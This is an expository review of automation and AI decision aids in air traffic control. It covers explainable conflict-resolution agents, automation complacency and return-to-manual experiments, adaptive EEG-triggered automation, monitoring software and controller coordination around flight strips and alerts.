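Mallard first simulates the planned flights up to an hour ahead, and is designed to allow for different winds, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It then classifies the earliest conflict by the aircraft's directions, speeds, and climbs or descents, and tries a ranked list of standard solutions. For two aircraft meeting head-on, it might move them into separate lanes 7 miles apart, which leaves 5 miles between them even if each strays 1 mile toward the other.

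After each change, Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If the change causes another conflict, it tries to solve that one too, up to three changes deep, before backtracking to try another option. With five options at each step, there could be 125 combinations of three changes. Mallard stops at the first combination that is safe for all the aircraft. If it finds none, it sends the two conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

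The resulting record links the type of conflict to the chosen solution and to the condition that will trigger each instruction. A controller can see, for example, that an aircraft will rejoin its route once it has passed the other one. Because the program actually used these steps, the record is a more dependable explanation than one that developers add afterward to an opaque model. But it cannot show that the solution is the best available, since the search stops at the first safe one. It would also accurately record a wrong decision based on a poor wind forecast.

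Kent and colleagues propose two displays for Mallard. One would let instructors and controllers replay its full reasoning in training. The other, for live work, would mainly show controllers the intended paths, the instructions ready to issue and any conflict alerts. The developers have not yet tested these displays with controllers. British controllers who walked through examples found the logic broadly familiar, but Mallard still has to take the full trainee assessment.

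Controllers have judged two simpler ways of making Hawk and Falcon transparent. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched the agents control simulated traffic and commented aloud. One technique highlighted the "relevant aircraft", the ones that constrain what the agent can safely do with a selected aircraft. The other showed Falcon's plan for each aircraft. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of the instructions it had already given.

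Highlighting the relevant aircraft helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed the gap closes by only 1 mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered Hawk too cautious. They also saw that Hawk kept directing an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, but they could not tell why. Falcon's plans gave them more information, which one controller described as "a lot to interpret".

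Greater transparency did not necessarily increase trust. Controllers became more negative when they saw an agent repeatedly fail to act early on a conflict. That may be good, because the displays helped them notice poor work. The findings are preliminary and come from comments, not workload measurements, so they show what controllers could diagnose but not how much effort it took.

### When an explanation saves work

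*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) argues that researchers have often designed explanations from their own intuitions, and that these explanations have worked no better than none. One reason may be the time it takes to read them. In the invented example above, the tool saved 6 seconds per conflict at 70 percent acceptance. If the controller spent 10 seconds reading an explanation each time, that gain would become a loss of 4 seconds.

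Suppose instead that the controller opens the explanation only when inclined to reject a proposal, which happens in 30 percent of cases. Reading then takes an average of 3 seconds per conflict. Each change of mind saves 30 seconds of planning, so the explanation makes up for the reading time only if it persuades the controller in at least a third of those cases. This supports the framework described by Cartocci and colleagues, in which explanations help most when controllers disagree with the advice or have to document a decision. When the advice already matches their expectations, an explanation may only add to their workload.

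Persuading the controller is useful only if the proposal is sound. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, and adding explanations raises the acceptance rate from 70 to 85 percent for sound proposals and from 10 to 25 percent for unsafe ones. Overall acceptance rises from about 69 to 84 percent, but controllers also accept 5 unsafe proposals instead of 2.

In signal detection terms, the controllers have lowered their criterion for accepting advice, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, is slightly lower, with a d′ of about 1.7 instead of 1.8. An experiment that offered only sound advice would show the higher acceptance but not the harm. To test an explanation properly, researchers have to include some bad proposals and measure whether controllers reject more of them.

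Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training, planning and reviews afterward, rather than during tasks under time pressure. Controllers can then learn how a program works and where it fails, and may later need less explanation at the radar screen. But two controllers in that study warned against introducing such tools too early, because trainees might copy the program before developing strategies of their own, and would then have no independent plan to compare with its advice.

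### What European guidance asks of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes timing in its definition of explainability. As Cartocci and colleagues quote it, an application must give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how it produces its results, with appropriate detail and at an appropriate time. A heat map that takes a minute to study might meet this definition in a planning room but not during a busy period on the radio. Mallard's two displays fit the definition better in principle, if controllers can switch from the simple one to the detailed one quickly enough.

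EASA treats explainability as one of three elements of transparency, along with traceability and open communication about a system's limitations. Communicating limitations would matter if, for example, a tool ignored bad weather, as the controllers in Toulouse thought the algorithm might. With a clear notice, they would know to check the weather themselves, which they would not learn from a detailed account of how the algorithm compared flight paths.

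The survey reports that EASA wants automation in aviation to follow a human-centric design. Besides a button for rejecting suggested resolutions, such a design has to give controllers time to check each one, enough information to find a fault in it and a workable alternative if they reject it, because they cannot oversee the tool without these. In the invented example, if a proposal arrives 30 seconds before its turn is due, a controller who spends 15 seconds checking it has only 15 left to devise a replacement, which takes 30.

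Personalized tools raise a further problem for approval. MAHALO's coordinator told CORDIS that inspecting and certifying each of a neural network's thousands of parameters would be nearly impossible. According to the survey, developers would also have to keep verifying a model that continues to learn from its controller. A provider could avoid this by freezing the model after approval, but controllers change their habits as they gain experience and as routes change. The frozen model's advice would gradually stop matching the controller's own solutions, and checking it would take longer.

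## What happens to a controller's monitoring when a tool takes it over

When a tool proposes a solution for the controller to check, the controller is still working on the conflict. Other tools take over the search for conflicts or resolve them without asking, which leaves the controller mainly monitoring the tool. Researchers have argued since the 1980s that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Experiments have found benefits while a tool works, but in several cases slower or poorer responses when it fails. Most of the tools in these experiments follow fixed rules or a script. Machine learning is used mainly to estimate a controller's mental state from brain recordings.

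### The arguments of Bainbridge and Wiener

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work left for people when an industrial plant or an aircraft is automated. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But Bainbridge wrote that people can watch attentively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom run the process by hand also lose the skill of doing so. And because they have only been watching, they don't know the state of the process as well as if they had been controlling it, so they have to work it out after the failure, when time is short.

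Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal operation. A more reliable system makes the problem worse, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

Controllers who search for conflicts themselves compare altitudes and directions, and so learn where each aircraft is going. If a tool does the searching, they lose this way of learning it. Bainbridge's argument therefore implies that controllers will be slow to find a conflict the tool has missed, and slower still after the tool has worked reliably for years.

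Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the same decade, was more concerned with when automation saves work. He used the term "clumsy automation" for flight computers that reduced pilots' work during the cruise, when they had little to do, but added work near the airport, where a change of runway could mean retyping the approach.

A conflict probe could have the same fault, because controllers have to keep its data up to date. As an invented example, suppose a probe saves 3 minutes of searching in every 15-minute period, and each instruction takes 4 seconds to type. In a quiet period with 10 instructions, typing takes 40 seconds and the controller gains 2 minutes 20 seconds, but in a busy period with 60, typing takes 4 minutes and the controller loses 1 minute. The probe may save more searching in heavy traffic, though, because there are many more pairs of aircraft to compare, and this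 could cancel the loss.

Researchers have to make the tool fail and measure how people respond if they want to test Bainbridge's argument, while testing Wiener's means measuring workload separately in quiet and busy traffic.

### Watching when little happens

Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive to rare signals over a long period. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, cite a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent during half an hour of a monotonous task. In their own laboratory test, 13 students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. The students reacted significantly more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first.

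Controllers today rarely have as little to do as people in the laboratory task, because they also talk to pilots and handle handoffs, but a highly automated system could bring their work closer to it. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, simulated such a system with 14 professional Italian controllers. A program planned the arrivals and sent most of the instructions to the aircraft. The controllers monitored it and were to intervene only in conflicts and emergencies, which seldom occurred. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that long periods of this work reduced vigilance and produced signs of being "out of the loop", their term for the loss of attention, awareness and skill in people who supervise automation.

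Sebastiani and colleagues analysed recordings of ten professional controllers, apparently from the same trial. They trained a program to estimate vigilance from EEG, using a short session whose first five minutes they labelled as high vigilance and last five as low. The program's vigilance index then fell significantly over a 45-minute session. Anything else that changes during a session, such as physical tiredness or the contact between electrodes and skin, could also lower the index. In the laboratory test, a similar index correlated only weakly with the students' reaction times (−0.24). It is plausible that the controllers became less vigilant, but the falling index doesn't show that they would have missed a conflict.

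### What people gain while the tool works

In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) measured a large saving in a very simple task. They showed 24 engineering students still pictures of two aircraft at the same altitude. The students had ten seconds to press a key if they thought the aircraft were in conflict. One group also saw a diagram around one of the aircraft, with a red zone marking the combinations of speed and heading that would cause a conflict. The diagram was always correct, so these students could answer by checking whether the tip of the aircraft's speed line lay inside the red zone.

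| Average result | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Rated difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 4.56 | 1.53 |
| Conflicts missed | 20.9% | 6.6% |
| Safe pairs reported as conflicts | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Time to report a conflict | 4.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the aircraft that could carry the diagram | 29% | 57% |
| Time spent looking at the other aircraft | 25% | 13% |

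All these differences are statistically significant except the one in safe pairs reported as conflicts. The signal detection measure of sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.7 to 2.6, so the students with the diagram were better at telling conflicts from safe pairs.

The 11 students with the diagram could have answered every question correctly by reading it, but some misunderstood it. In six of the safe pictures, the speed line ran through the red zone and ended beyond it, and each time three or four of the students wrongly reported a conflict. The group also looked much less at the second aircraft and at the paths toward the crossing point. This did no harm in the experiment, but if the diagram had been wrong, they would have had less information to help them notice.

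The results allow a rough estimate of how often the diagram could fail before it did more harm than good. In the worst case, students would miss every conflict that the diagram failed to show. If it failed to show a share f of all conflicts, they would miss

f + 0.066 × (1 − f)

of them in total. This equals the 20.9 percent that the other group missed when f is about 15 percent. An aid can leave people helpless whenever it fails and still reduce the total number of conflicts they miss, as long as it fails rarely enough.

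Air traffic control providers may want to use the time a tool saves to handle more traffic. *An Integrated Tool Suite for En Route Radar Controllers in NextGen* describes a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center of seven neighbouring high-altitude sectors. Preliminary data suggested that controllers with advanced planning tools could handle more traffic than was usual at the time with an acceptable workload.

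But the extra traffic uses up the time that controllers would need if the tools failed. Suppose each aircraft takes 40 seconds of work every ten minutes without the tools and 25 seconds with them. A controller could then handle 15 aircraft without the tools or 24 with them. If the tools fail with 24 aircraft in the sector, the controller has 16 minutes of work to do every ten minutes.

In an FAA simulation, Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 professional en route controllers in light and heavy traffic, each as either a radar controller or a planning controller. The controllers used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a conflict probe combined with trial planning, a function for testing a change before issuing it. More automation raised workload and lowered situation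 awareness, but where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they judged it better with more automation.

Eye tracking offers a possible explanation. With more automation, planning controllers looked more at the tool and less at the radar display. They may have known less about where the aircraft were because they were reading the tool's predictions, and that reading took effort. The predictions could still have helped them make better decisions. Heavy traffic drew their attention back to the radar display. Controllers also trusted the automation less in heavy traffic, when help would have been most useful. That is consistent with Wiener's concern, although lower trust doesn't show that the tool added work.

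The controllers had never seen the tool before the study, so some of the extra workload may have come from learning it. The conditions differed both in how much of the monitoring the tool did and in how controllers kept their flight records. The results cannot show which of these changes lowered situation awareness, or whether the effect would have faded after a few months of use.

### What happens when the tool fails

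Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers with a conflict-detection aid in simulated traffic where pilots had more freedom to choose their paths. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload than without it. In a second experiment, the aid made errors, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

Rovira and Parasuraman's experiments did not settle whether an error-prone aid is better or worse than none. The aid was worse than none for the conflict in Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. But it might still have reduced the total number of missed conflicts, as in the calculation for the students' diagram. A provider deciding whether to buy such a tool would need to know both the total number of missed conflicts and how the tool performs on the conflicts controllers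 find hardest.

The consequences of a failure may also depend on the degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does. Researchers usually distinguish between gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and acting. A conflict probe analyses information. A tool that proposes a turn recommends a decision, and one that sends the turn to the aircraft also acts.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but had poorer situation awareness and coped worse with failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They expect the drawbacks to appear mainly when automation goes beyond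 analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, although there are exceptions and the theory has critics.

Griffiths and colleagues compared automation that points out possible conflicts with automation that resolves them. At the University of Western Australia, 204 students controlled a simulated sector that usually held about eight aircraft. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students had to decide which pairs would conflict and resolve those conflicts themselves. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by climbing one aircraft 1,000 feet, then recorded the change in a log.

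Over 90 minutes, each version of the tool dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and failed on the same six. In those six, one version didn't highlight the pair of aircraft and the other didn't climb either aircraft, so the students had to notice the conflict and act. This is known as return to manual control.

Students using the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. In that time, two aircraft meeting head-on at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, come 3.4 miles closer. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved or in their workload ratings, though the ratings tended to be lower with more automation (p = 0.08). The one clear advantage of the higher degree of automation was that students intervened less often when aircraft would have passed safely than did students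 who had to judge the highlighted pairs themselves. In a real sector, such interventions would mean unnecessary climbs.

No group in the main experiment worked without automation, so the 12.1 seconds is the difference between two tools, not the effect of using a tool at all. The difference may be larger in real operations. The automation failed once every 15 minutes on average, far more often than a provider would accept, and the simulation paused every three minutes for questions. Both probably kept the students more alert than a long, quiet shift would. If failures had been rare, the students who only watched might have fallen further behind.

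During the pauses, students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. When a student's workload was 1 point above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 80 percent of them would then resolve about 70 percent. The factor for fatigue was 1.40. These students were more likely to overlook a failure when they felt busier than usual, whereas Bainbridge worried about people with too little to do. Higher trust was associated with better detection, although an earlier study by the same group had linked it with slower responses. The new experiment also did not reproduce the earlier result on fatigue, so these relations are still uncertain.

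*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) found no significant adverse effect when automation malfunctioned. Twenty controllers in Toulouse, 17 of whom provided usable data, handled more than 15 aircraft at a time for 24 minutes. For the first eight minutes they had several extra tools, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing an aircraft's speed. They worked the next eight minutes with roughly today's equipment. The tools then returned with faults, and the conflict solver marked some conflicts as handled without resolving them.

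The controllers' ratings of their own work, an expert's ratings and a combined performance index showed no significant differences between the three periods. This is weak evidence that the faults did no harm, because eight minutes is too short for skills to fade and leaves little time for vigilance to decline. All the controllers also went through the periods in the same order, so practice gained by the last period may have offset the effect of the faults.

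The performance index is also oddly constructed. It divides the expert's rating by the controller's own rating, and then by the time the controller took to answer a question on the screen. If the expert gives two equally quick controllers a 4, the one who rates himself 2 scores twice as high as the one who rates himself 4. A more direct test would measure how many of the unresolved conflicts the controllers noticed, and how soon.

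The table compares these experiments with the meta-analysis. A dash marks an outcome for which a study has no main result.

| Study and comparison | Routine performance | Workload | Situation awareness | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onnasch and colleagues: higher against lower degree | Better | Lower | Worse | Worse |
| Willems and Heiney: more against less automation, 16 controllers | Better where experts saw a difference | Higher | Worse | — |
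| Metzger and Parasuraman: aid against no aid, experienced controllers | Better | Lower | — | Worse for one conflict |
| Eisma and colleagues: diagram against none, 24 students | Better | Rated difficulty much lower | —, but gaze narrower | — |
| Griffiths and colleagues: higher against lower degree, 204 students | — | No significant difference | — | Slower, about as accurate |
| Borghini and colleagues: extra tools, none, faulty tools, 17 controllers | No significant difference | — | — | No significant difference |

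The studies agree most on routine performance and least on workload. This may be partly because a tool that only analyses information gives people more to read while they still have to make every decision. A tool that also acts is more likely to save work because it can remove whole steps from the job, but it also gives the controller less reason to follow the traffic. If the meta-analysis is right, designers will find it hard to save the most work without causing the worst problems after a failure.

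### Automation that adapts to the controller

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the situation or the user's state. It could take on more work when the controller is overloaded, or return some when the controller's attention is fading.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tried to relieve overload in an experiment with 12 students who had almost finished controller training, reported in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016). A machine-learning program first used three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic to learn how each student's EEG changed with workload. During the test, it averaged its workload estimates over 30 seconds. When the average rose above a threshold, the display showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that did not concern the sector, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking and made conflict alerts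 easier to notice.

The program switched these aids on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic. In hard traffic, the EEG workload index was lower with the aids than in a session without them (p = 0.04), and students responded faster (p = 0.045). Students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), but each rating covered a whole session, including the easy part.

Aricò and colleagues did not test aids that stayed on all the time, so their experiment can't show that adapting the display was useful. A display that was always cleaner might have helped just as much without any brain recording. The index also relies partly on the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, which responds to how much there is to see as well as to mental effort. Hiding aircraft could therefore lower the index without reducing mental effort by the same amount.

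The averaging also makes the system slow to respond. If workload jumps suddenly and the threshold is halfway between the old and new levels, a 30-second average takes about 15 seconds to reach it. This delay hardly matters when traffic builds up gradually, but it would use up more than a third of the warning time for a conflict alert with a 40-second look-ahead.

Di Flumeri and colleagues used the opposite approach in their simulation with Italian professionals. Their program estimated vigilance from EEG and eye tracking and returned some tasks to the controller when vigilance fell. They report that this kept controllers more involved, according to the brain and eye recordings, performance measures and the controllers' own accounts. But in a later analysis, Sebastiani and colleagues found that the vigilance index fell significantly over the session both with and without the adaptive system.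 Adaptation may still have slowed the decline.

The two approaches can also conflict. Judging by the evidence of Griffiths and colleagues, automation that takes over more when a controller is busy does so when people are less likely to notice its failures. It may still be worthwhile if it lowers workload enough to restore their attention. Automation that returns work to an inattentive controller has to make sure the controller has noticed. If the system stops accepting aircraft automatically while the controller is looking elsewhere, an aircraft could reach the boundary without being accepted because the controller assumes the system is still accepting them.

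Aids like those of Aricò and colleagues avoid this problem because they change the display and leave every decision with the controller, but the program might hide an aircraft that later turns toward the sector. A provider could also return some conflict detection to controllers at fixed times in quiet periods. This would need no electrodes, and controllers would know in advance when they had to search for conflicts themselves.

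### Software that monitors the other tools

Designers could have another program check the tools instead of trying to keep the controller attentive. AISA, a European research project led by Tomislav Radisic of the University of Zagreb, built a prototype that does this. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, the prototype stores facts about the traffic in a knowledge graph, a network of objects and the relationships between them. It draws conclusions from those facts and compares them with another tool's output. For example, if a conflict detector flags two aircraft, the graph may show that they are not in conflict. The project intended the prototype as a framework in which controllers could safely use machine-learning tools.

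Radisic told CORDIS that the prototype worked as expected in simulations with controllers, and sometimes reacted to false outputs that the controllers had been unable to catch. This is encouraging, but it is the project coordinator's own account and includes no figures for how many errors the prototype caught or how often it flagged a correct output as false.

The work a monitoring program saved would depend on how many of the tool's errors it caught and how many correct outputs it flagged by mistake. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The monitoring program flags 18 of the wrong ones, but also 2 percent of the correct ones, or about 20. The controller then has about 38 flagged outputs to check instead of 1,000 to watch, which is a large saving even though about half of the 38 are correct. The two errors that the monitoring program misses may also be harder for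 the controller to doubt, because they have now passed an automated check.

The saving would be smaller if both programs made the same mistakes. In West African airspace, duplicate tracks caused most of the false conflict alerts. A monitoring program that received the same tracks could also count one aircraft as two, unless it had flight plans or other information showing there was only one. Independent data would therefore help more than a better method of analysing the same data.

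Controllers still have to be told about each disagreement, and the project has not found a good way to do this. The prototype used recorded speech, which controllers generally disliked because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Some also found that the information came too early. A message about a problem that is still minutes away may help a planning controller, but it gives a radar controller one more thing to remember. Radisic plans to develop a visual display instead. That would give controllers another part of the screen to check, and in the FAA simulation a new screen drew planning controllers' attention away from the radar.

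### How far the student results apply to professionals

Students can show how people generally divide their attention between a display and an aid. The engineering students needed no knowledge of air traffic control to compare two moving objects, but they judged one pair of aircraft at a time, from a still picture, and had no radio calls to answer. Griffiths and colleagues used moving traffic and added handoffs, which makes their result more relevant, but they also say it needs testing with experts in realistic simulations. Metzger and Parasuraman's experienced controllers also did worse on a conflict when the aid made errors, so the drop in performance after a failure is not limited to beginners, although its size may differ with experience.

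The benefits probably carry over less well to professionals. The students without the diagram missed about one conflict in five, so an aid had plenty of room to help. If professionals miss 1 percent of conflicts unaided and 0.3 percent with a correct aid, the aid could omit only about 0.7 percent of conflicts before it did more harm than good, assuming the worst case in which they miss every conflict it omits. For the students, the limit was 15 percent. A tool that helps novices may not be good enough for skilled people, because they gain less from an aid and have more to lose by depending on it.

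Professionals may do much better than the worst case, because they know the usual traffic and tend to look for conflicts before an alert appears. They may also recognise a wrong output that a student would accept. It is unclear how long they keep these abilities if a tool does most of the searching. Bainbridge's point about lost practice concerns months and years, while the longest of these experiments gave people 90 minutes with the automation. Providers could test this in refresher training by switching off the tool in a simulator and comparing how quickly controllers find conflicts after one year of using it and after five.

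## Coordination between controllers who share an automated tool

A tool that helps controllers find conflicts also changes what they need to tell each other. One controller may see a warning that a colleague has missed, or may not know that a colleague has already dealt with one. Most of the evidence comes from flight strips and conflict probes, which do not use machine learning. AI assistants that would take over some of the work are still research prototypes.

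### Speech, gestures and flight strips

Controllers who sit side by side learn a lot from each other without asking. When the radar controller clears an aircraft to 33,000 feet, the planning controller overhears the new altitude and learns that the radar controller has noticed the aircraft. Controllers can also identify a pair of aircraft faster by pointing at them on the display than by reading out their call signs. A phone call to another sector takes longer, but each controller hears the other agree.

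A paper flight strip is a narrow slip in a plastic holder that shows one flight's call sign, route and altitude. Controllers write their instructions on it, so a partner can see at a glance what has changed. They slide a strip halfway out of its row to mark an unsolved problem. When they hand a strip to a colleague, they pass on the task and the notes on it.

*The Effects of Workload and Decision Support Automation* (Bailey, Willems and Peterson, 2001) describes a field study in which observers coded 24 hours of communication between radar and planning controllers at an American en route center. About 40 percent of the messages concerned conflicts or spacing, and 15 percent concerned routes. Planning controllers seemed to start more of the exchanges, since 56 percent of their messages were statements, while 43 percent of the radar controllers' messages were answers. About 30 percent of messages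 included a gesture, with or without speech, so equipment that blocks the controllers' view of each other could disrupt their work. The observers chose the busiest sectors, and controllers in quiet ones may communicate differently.

According to the same report, the FAA recorded 1,515 operational errors from January 1998 to the start of October 2000, and 379 of them involved coordination. Of the 135 coordination errors in en route centers, 40 arose between people working the same sector. Another 73 arose between different positions, a category that probably includes neighbouring sectors, because investigators recorded no errors under the separate heading for sectors. The FAA did not record what partners said to each other, so investigators depended on the controllers' memories. The database also leaves out misunderstandings that someone caught in time.

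### When strips became electronic

Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* reports that attempts to replace paper flight strips often failed because controllers would not give them up. Mackay spent four months with a team of en route controllers in Paris and compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She concluded that researchers did not know enough about the strips to simply remove them. *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips* (Berndtsson and Normark, 1999) reports that controllers in Copenhagen already coordinated largely through a combination of paper and a flight plan database.

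Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) reported the first quantitative study of strips in live traffic in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*. Controllers used strips in much the same way in many situations, but some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how the two partners worked together. A designer who watched only one team could therefore leave out something that another team needs.

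Digital strips have replaced paper in European centers for lower airspace. Earlier studies had expected this to radically change how controllers work, but *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) describes both changes and similarities. Paper has not disappeared completely. In *Back to the Future*, Domogala reports seeing a stand selling strips and holders at an industry exhibition in Geneva in 2024.

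An electronic strip can update on several screens at once, including one in another room. But a partner has to look at the screen to notice a typed change, whereas a hand reaching across the desk to a paper strip attracts attention. A paper strip is in only one place, so the person holding it is usually responsible for the task. When the same electronic strip appears on two screens, the software has to show who is responsible.

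### Whether a shared display reduces coordination

Two controllers who can see the same up-to-date information should have less to tell each other. This is clearly true of some routine messages, such as the phone call during a handoff that a heading code in the data block saves. In the American field study, handoffs, point outs, radio frequencies, strips and approvals from other sectors made up about a fifth of each partner's messages. These are the easiest topics to move to a screen. Conflicts, routes and altitudes made up more than 60 percent, and partners may still need to discuss those even when they see the same data.

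Bailey and colleagues also tested the claim in a simulation, apparently the same one Willems and Heiney used to measure workload and situation awareness. A retired controller coded video recordings of the teams. Only five of the eight teams provided usable data because of an error in assigning the conditions. The table gives the average number of messages per team in heavy traffic.

| Messages | Paper strips | Electronic strips and conflict detection | The same, plus a planning tool |
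|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 69.0 | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| About conflicts or spacing | 30.4 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| About altitude, apart from conflicts | 20.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Questions | 8.4 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Speech combined with gestures | 13.8 | 14.6 | 8.4 |

With the planning tool, teams exchanged 12 percent fewer messages than with paper, but a fifth more messages about conflicts. The screens may have replaced routine talk and given the partners more predicted conflicts to discuss. The differences could also be due to chance, since no difference between the tools was statistically significant. The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed 18 teams for even a 50 percent chance of detecting a modest difference. In light traffic, the total number of messages hardly changed, from 63.2 with paper to 61.0 with all the tools.

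Counting messages also cannot show whether coordination improved. Partners may talk less because they can get the information they need from the display, or because the planning controller is preoccupied with the tool. In the same simulation program, planning controllers looked at the radar less when they had more automation. It would be better to ask each partner what the other was about to do and compare the answers.

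### An alert near a sector boundary

Suppose aircraft F is leaving the west sector and aircraft G is leaving the east sector. They are at the same altitude and will meet head-on near the boundary in 40 seconds. Which controller can act most easily when the alert appears depends on how far the handoff of F has progressed.

| Stage of F's handoff | Who can talk to F | What may delay an instruction to F |
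|---|---|---|
| West has not yet offered F | West | West may not know what east plans for G |
| East has accepted F, but F has not changed frequency | West | West needs east's approval to change F's path |
| F's pilot is changing frequency | Nobody for a few seconds | No controller can reach the pilot |
| F has called east but is still in west's airspace | East | East normally has to coordinate a turn with west |

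In the second stage, the computer may already list F as east's aircraft and show the alert to east, although F's pilot is still listening to west. If east takes 8 seconds to understand the alert and 10 to call west, and west takes 5 to instruct F, 17 seconds remain. If G is still on east's frequency, east could turn G instead and have 27 seconds left. A controller facing an imminent collision would not wait for a colleague's approval, but would still need a pilot who can hear the instruction.

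Showing the alert to both controllers makes it more likely that one of them will reach a pilot in time, but they may also act at the same moment without knowing each other's choice. If the west controller turns eastbound aircraft F left and the east controller turns westbound aircraft G right, both aircraft move north and the conflict remains. When the alert concerns traffic farther from the boundary, the second controller just has another alert to dismiss. The FAA's 2007 alert study counted alerts about another sector's traffic as a kind of nuisance.

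Displaying which controller's frequency each pilot is using would help both controllers choose. Handoff status alone doesn't provide this information, so someone would have to enter the frequency change or the system would need to detect it.

### Two people who see the same alert

Within a sector, the radar and planning controllers are both responsible for separation, so an alert does not show which of them should act. The planning controller may expect the radar controller to act because the radar controller has the radio. The radar controller, busy with another pilot, may assume that the planning controller is already checking the two aircraft. If neither speaks, each can take the silence to mean that the other is handling the problem.

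Two controllers who share an alerting tool can miss more alerts than one would alone if each relies on the other to respond. Suppose each would respond to 95 percent of alerts when working alone, and their lapses are independent. If both respond as they would alone, together they miss only 0.25 percent of alerts. But if each leaves a fifth of the alerts to the other without saying so, each responds to only 76 percent, and together they miss about 5.8 percent, compared with 5 percent for one controller alone.

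Real partners should do better, because the planning controller can hear whether the radar controller gives an instruction. They can also ask each other a short question, such as "Are you watching that aircraft?", which the coding scheme that Bailey and colleagues used gives as an example of talk about traffic. A tool could show that one partner has acknowledged an alert, but that partner may only have silenced it. The other partner still needs to know whether someone has solved the conflict.

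Combining the two positions makes it clear who should act, but it also removes the second person who might have noticed a missed alert. This concern arose with the combined positions at Washington in 2025.

### When the planning controller finds the conflict first

A conflict probe can alert the planning controller to a conflict that the radar controller has not yet considered. The FAA's URET, the forerunner of today's EDST, alerted planning controllers to conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, according to Aviation Today (2002). The planning controller has to check the prediction, test a change and explain the plan to the radar controller, who gives the instruction. Meanwhile, the radar controller may be dealing with aircraft that will be close to each other in three minutes, and may expect the later conflict to disappear before it matters.

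The radar controller often has less time to spare than the planning controller. Suppose the radar controller would need 25 seconds to solve a conflict alone, and the planning controller needs 10 seconds to explain a solution. If the radar controller accepts 60 percent of these proposals, the explanations save an average of 0.6 × 25 − 10 = 5 seconds of the radar controller's time per conflict. At 40 percent acceptance, they save no time and still add to the planning controller's work. An early solution may still save fuel or need a smaller turn, which this calculation leaves out.

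URET's developers seem to have given little thought to this exchange. Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, analysed 21 interviews about the tool's design. They concluded that the developers had concentrated on building it well and had hardly considered how planning so far ahead would fit into controllers' existing work. The training the researchers observed taught controllers how to operate the screen but not how to combine it with the rest of the job. When URET was in service, controllers made little use of it for planning flight paths.

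The tool still seems to have brought some benefits. Corker and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that credited it with shorter flight paths and more approvals of pilots' requests. They also note that the controllers' union had negotiated financial incentives and limited immunity for operational errors, and that these terms affected the early evidence of the tool's success.

Differences between teams may explain why the benefits are hard to predict. For *Automation adoption and adaptation*, Bolic and Hansen (2005) interviewed experts and found that the use of URET varied between sector teams and between centers, and often differed from what its designers intended. They present these findings as a basis for further study. Controllers' responses to each other could help explain the variation between teams, since a planning controller whose partner usually rejects early proposals has good reason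 to stop making them.

### How controllers judge colleagues and tools

Two related field studies in Britain describe what controllers know about each other that a computer may not. In one, reported by Procter and Rouncefield (2025) in *Trustworthy AI*, researchers observed controllers in two operations rooms and in simulator training, and interviewed 12 of them for an average of an hour each. The work is part of Project Bluebird, which also developed the agents Hawk, Falcon and Mallard.

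British controllers use "coordination" to mean an agreement between two sectors on the heading and level at which an aircraft will cross the boundary. Delivering the aircraft in any other way counts as bad controlling. Controllers work in watches, groups that share shifts, and each watch develops its own ways of using airspace and equipment. Members teach each other where a tool is useful and where it tends to go wrong.

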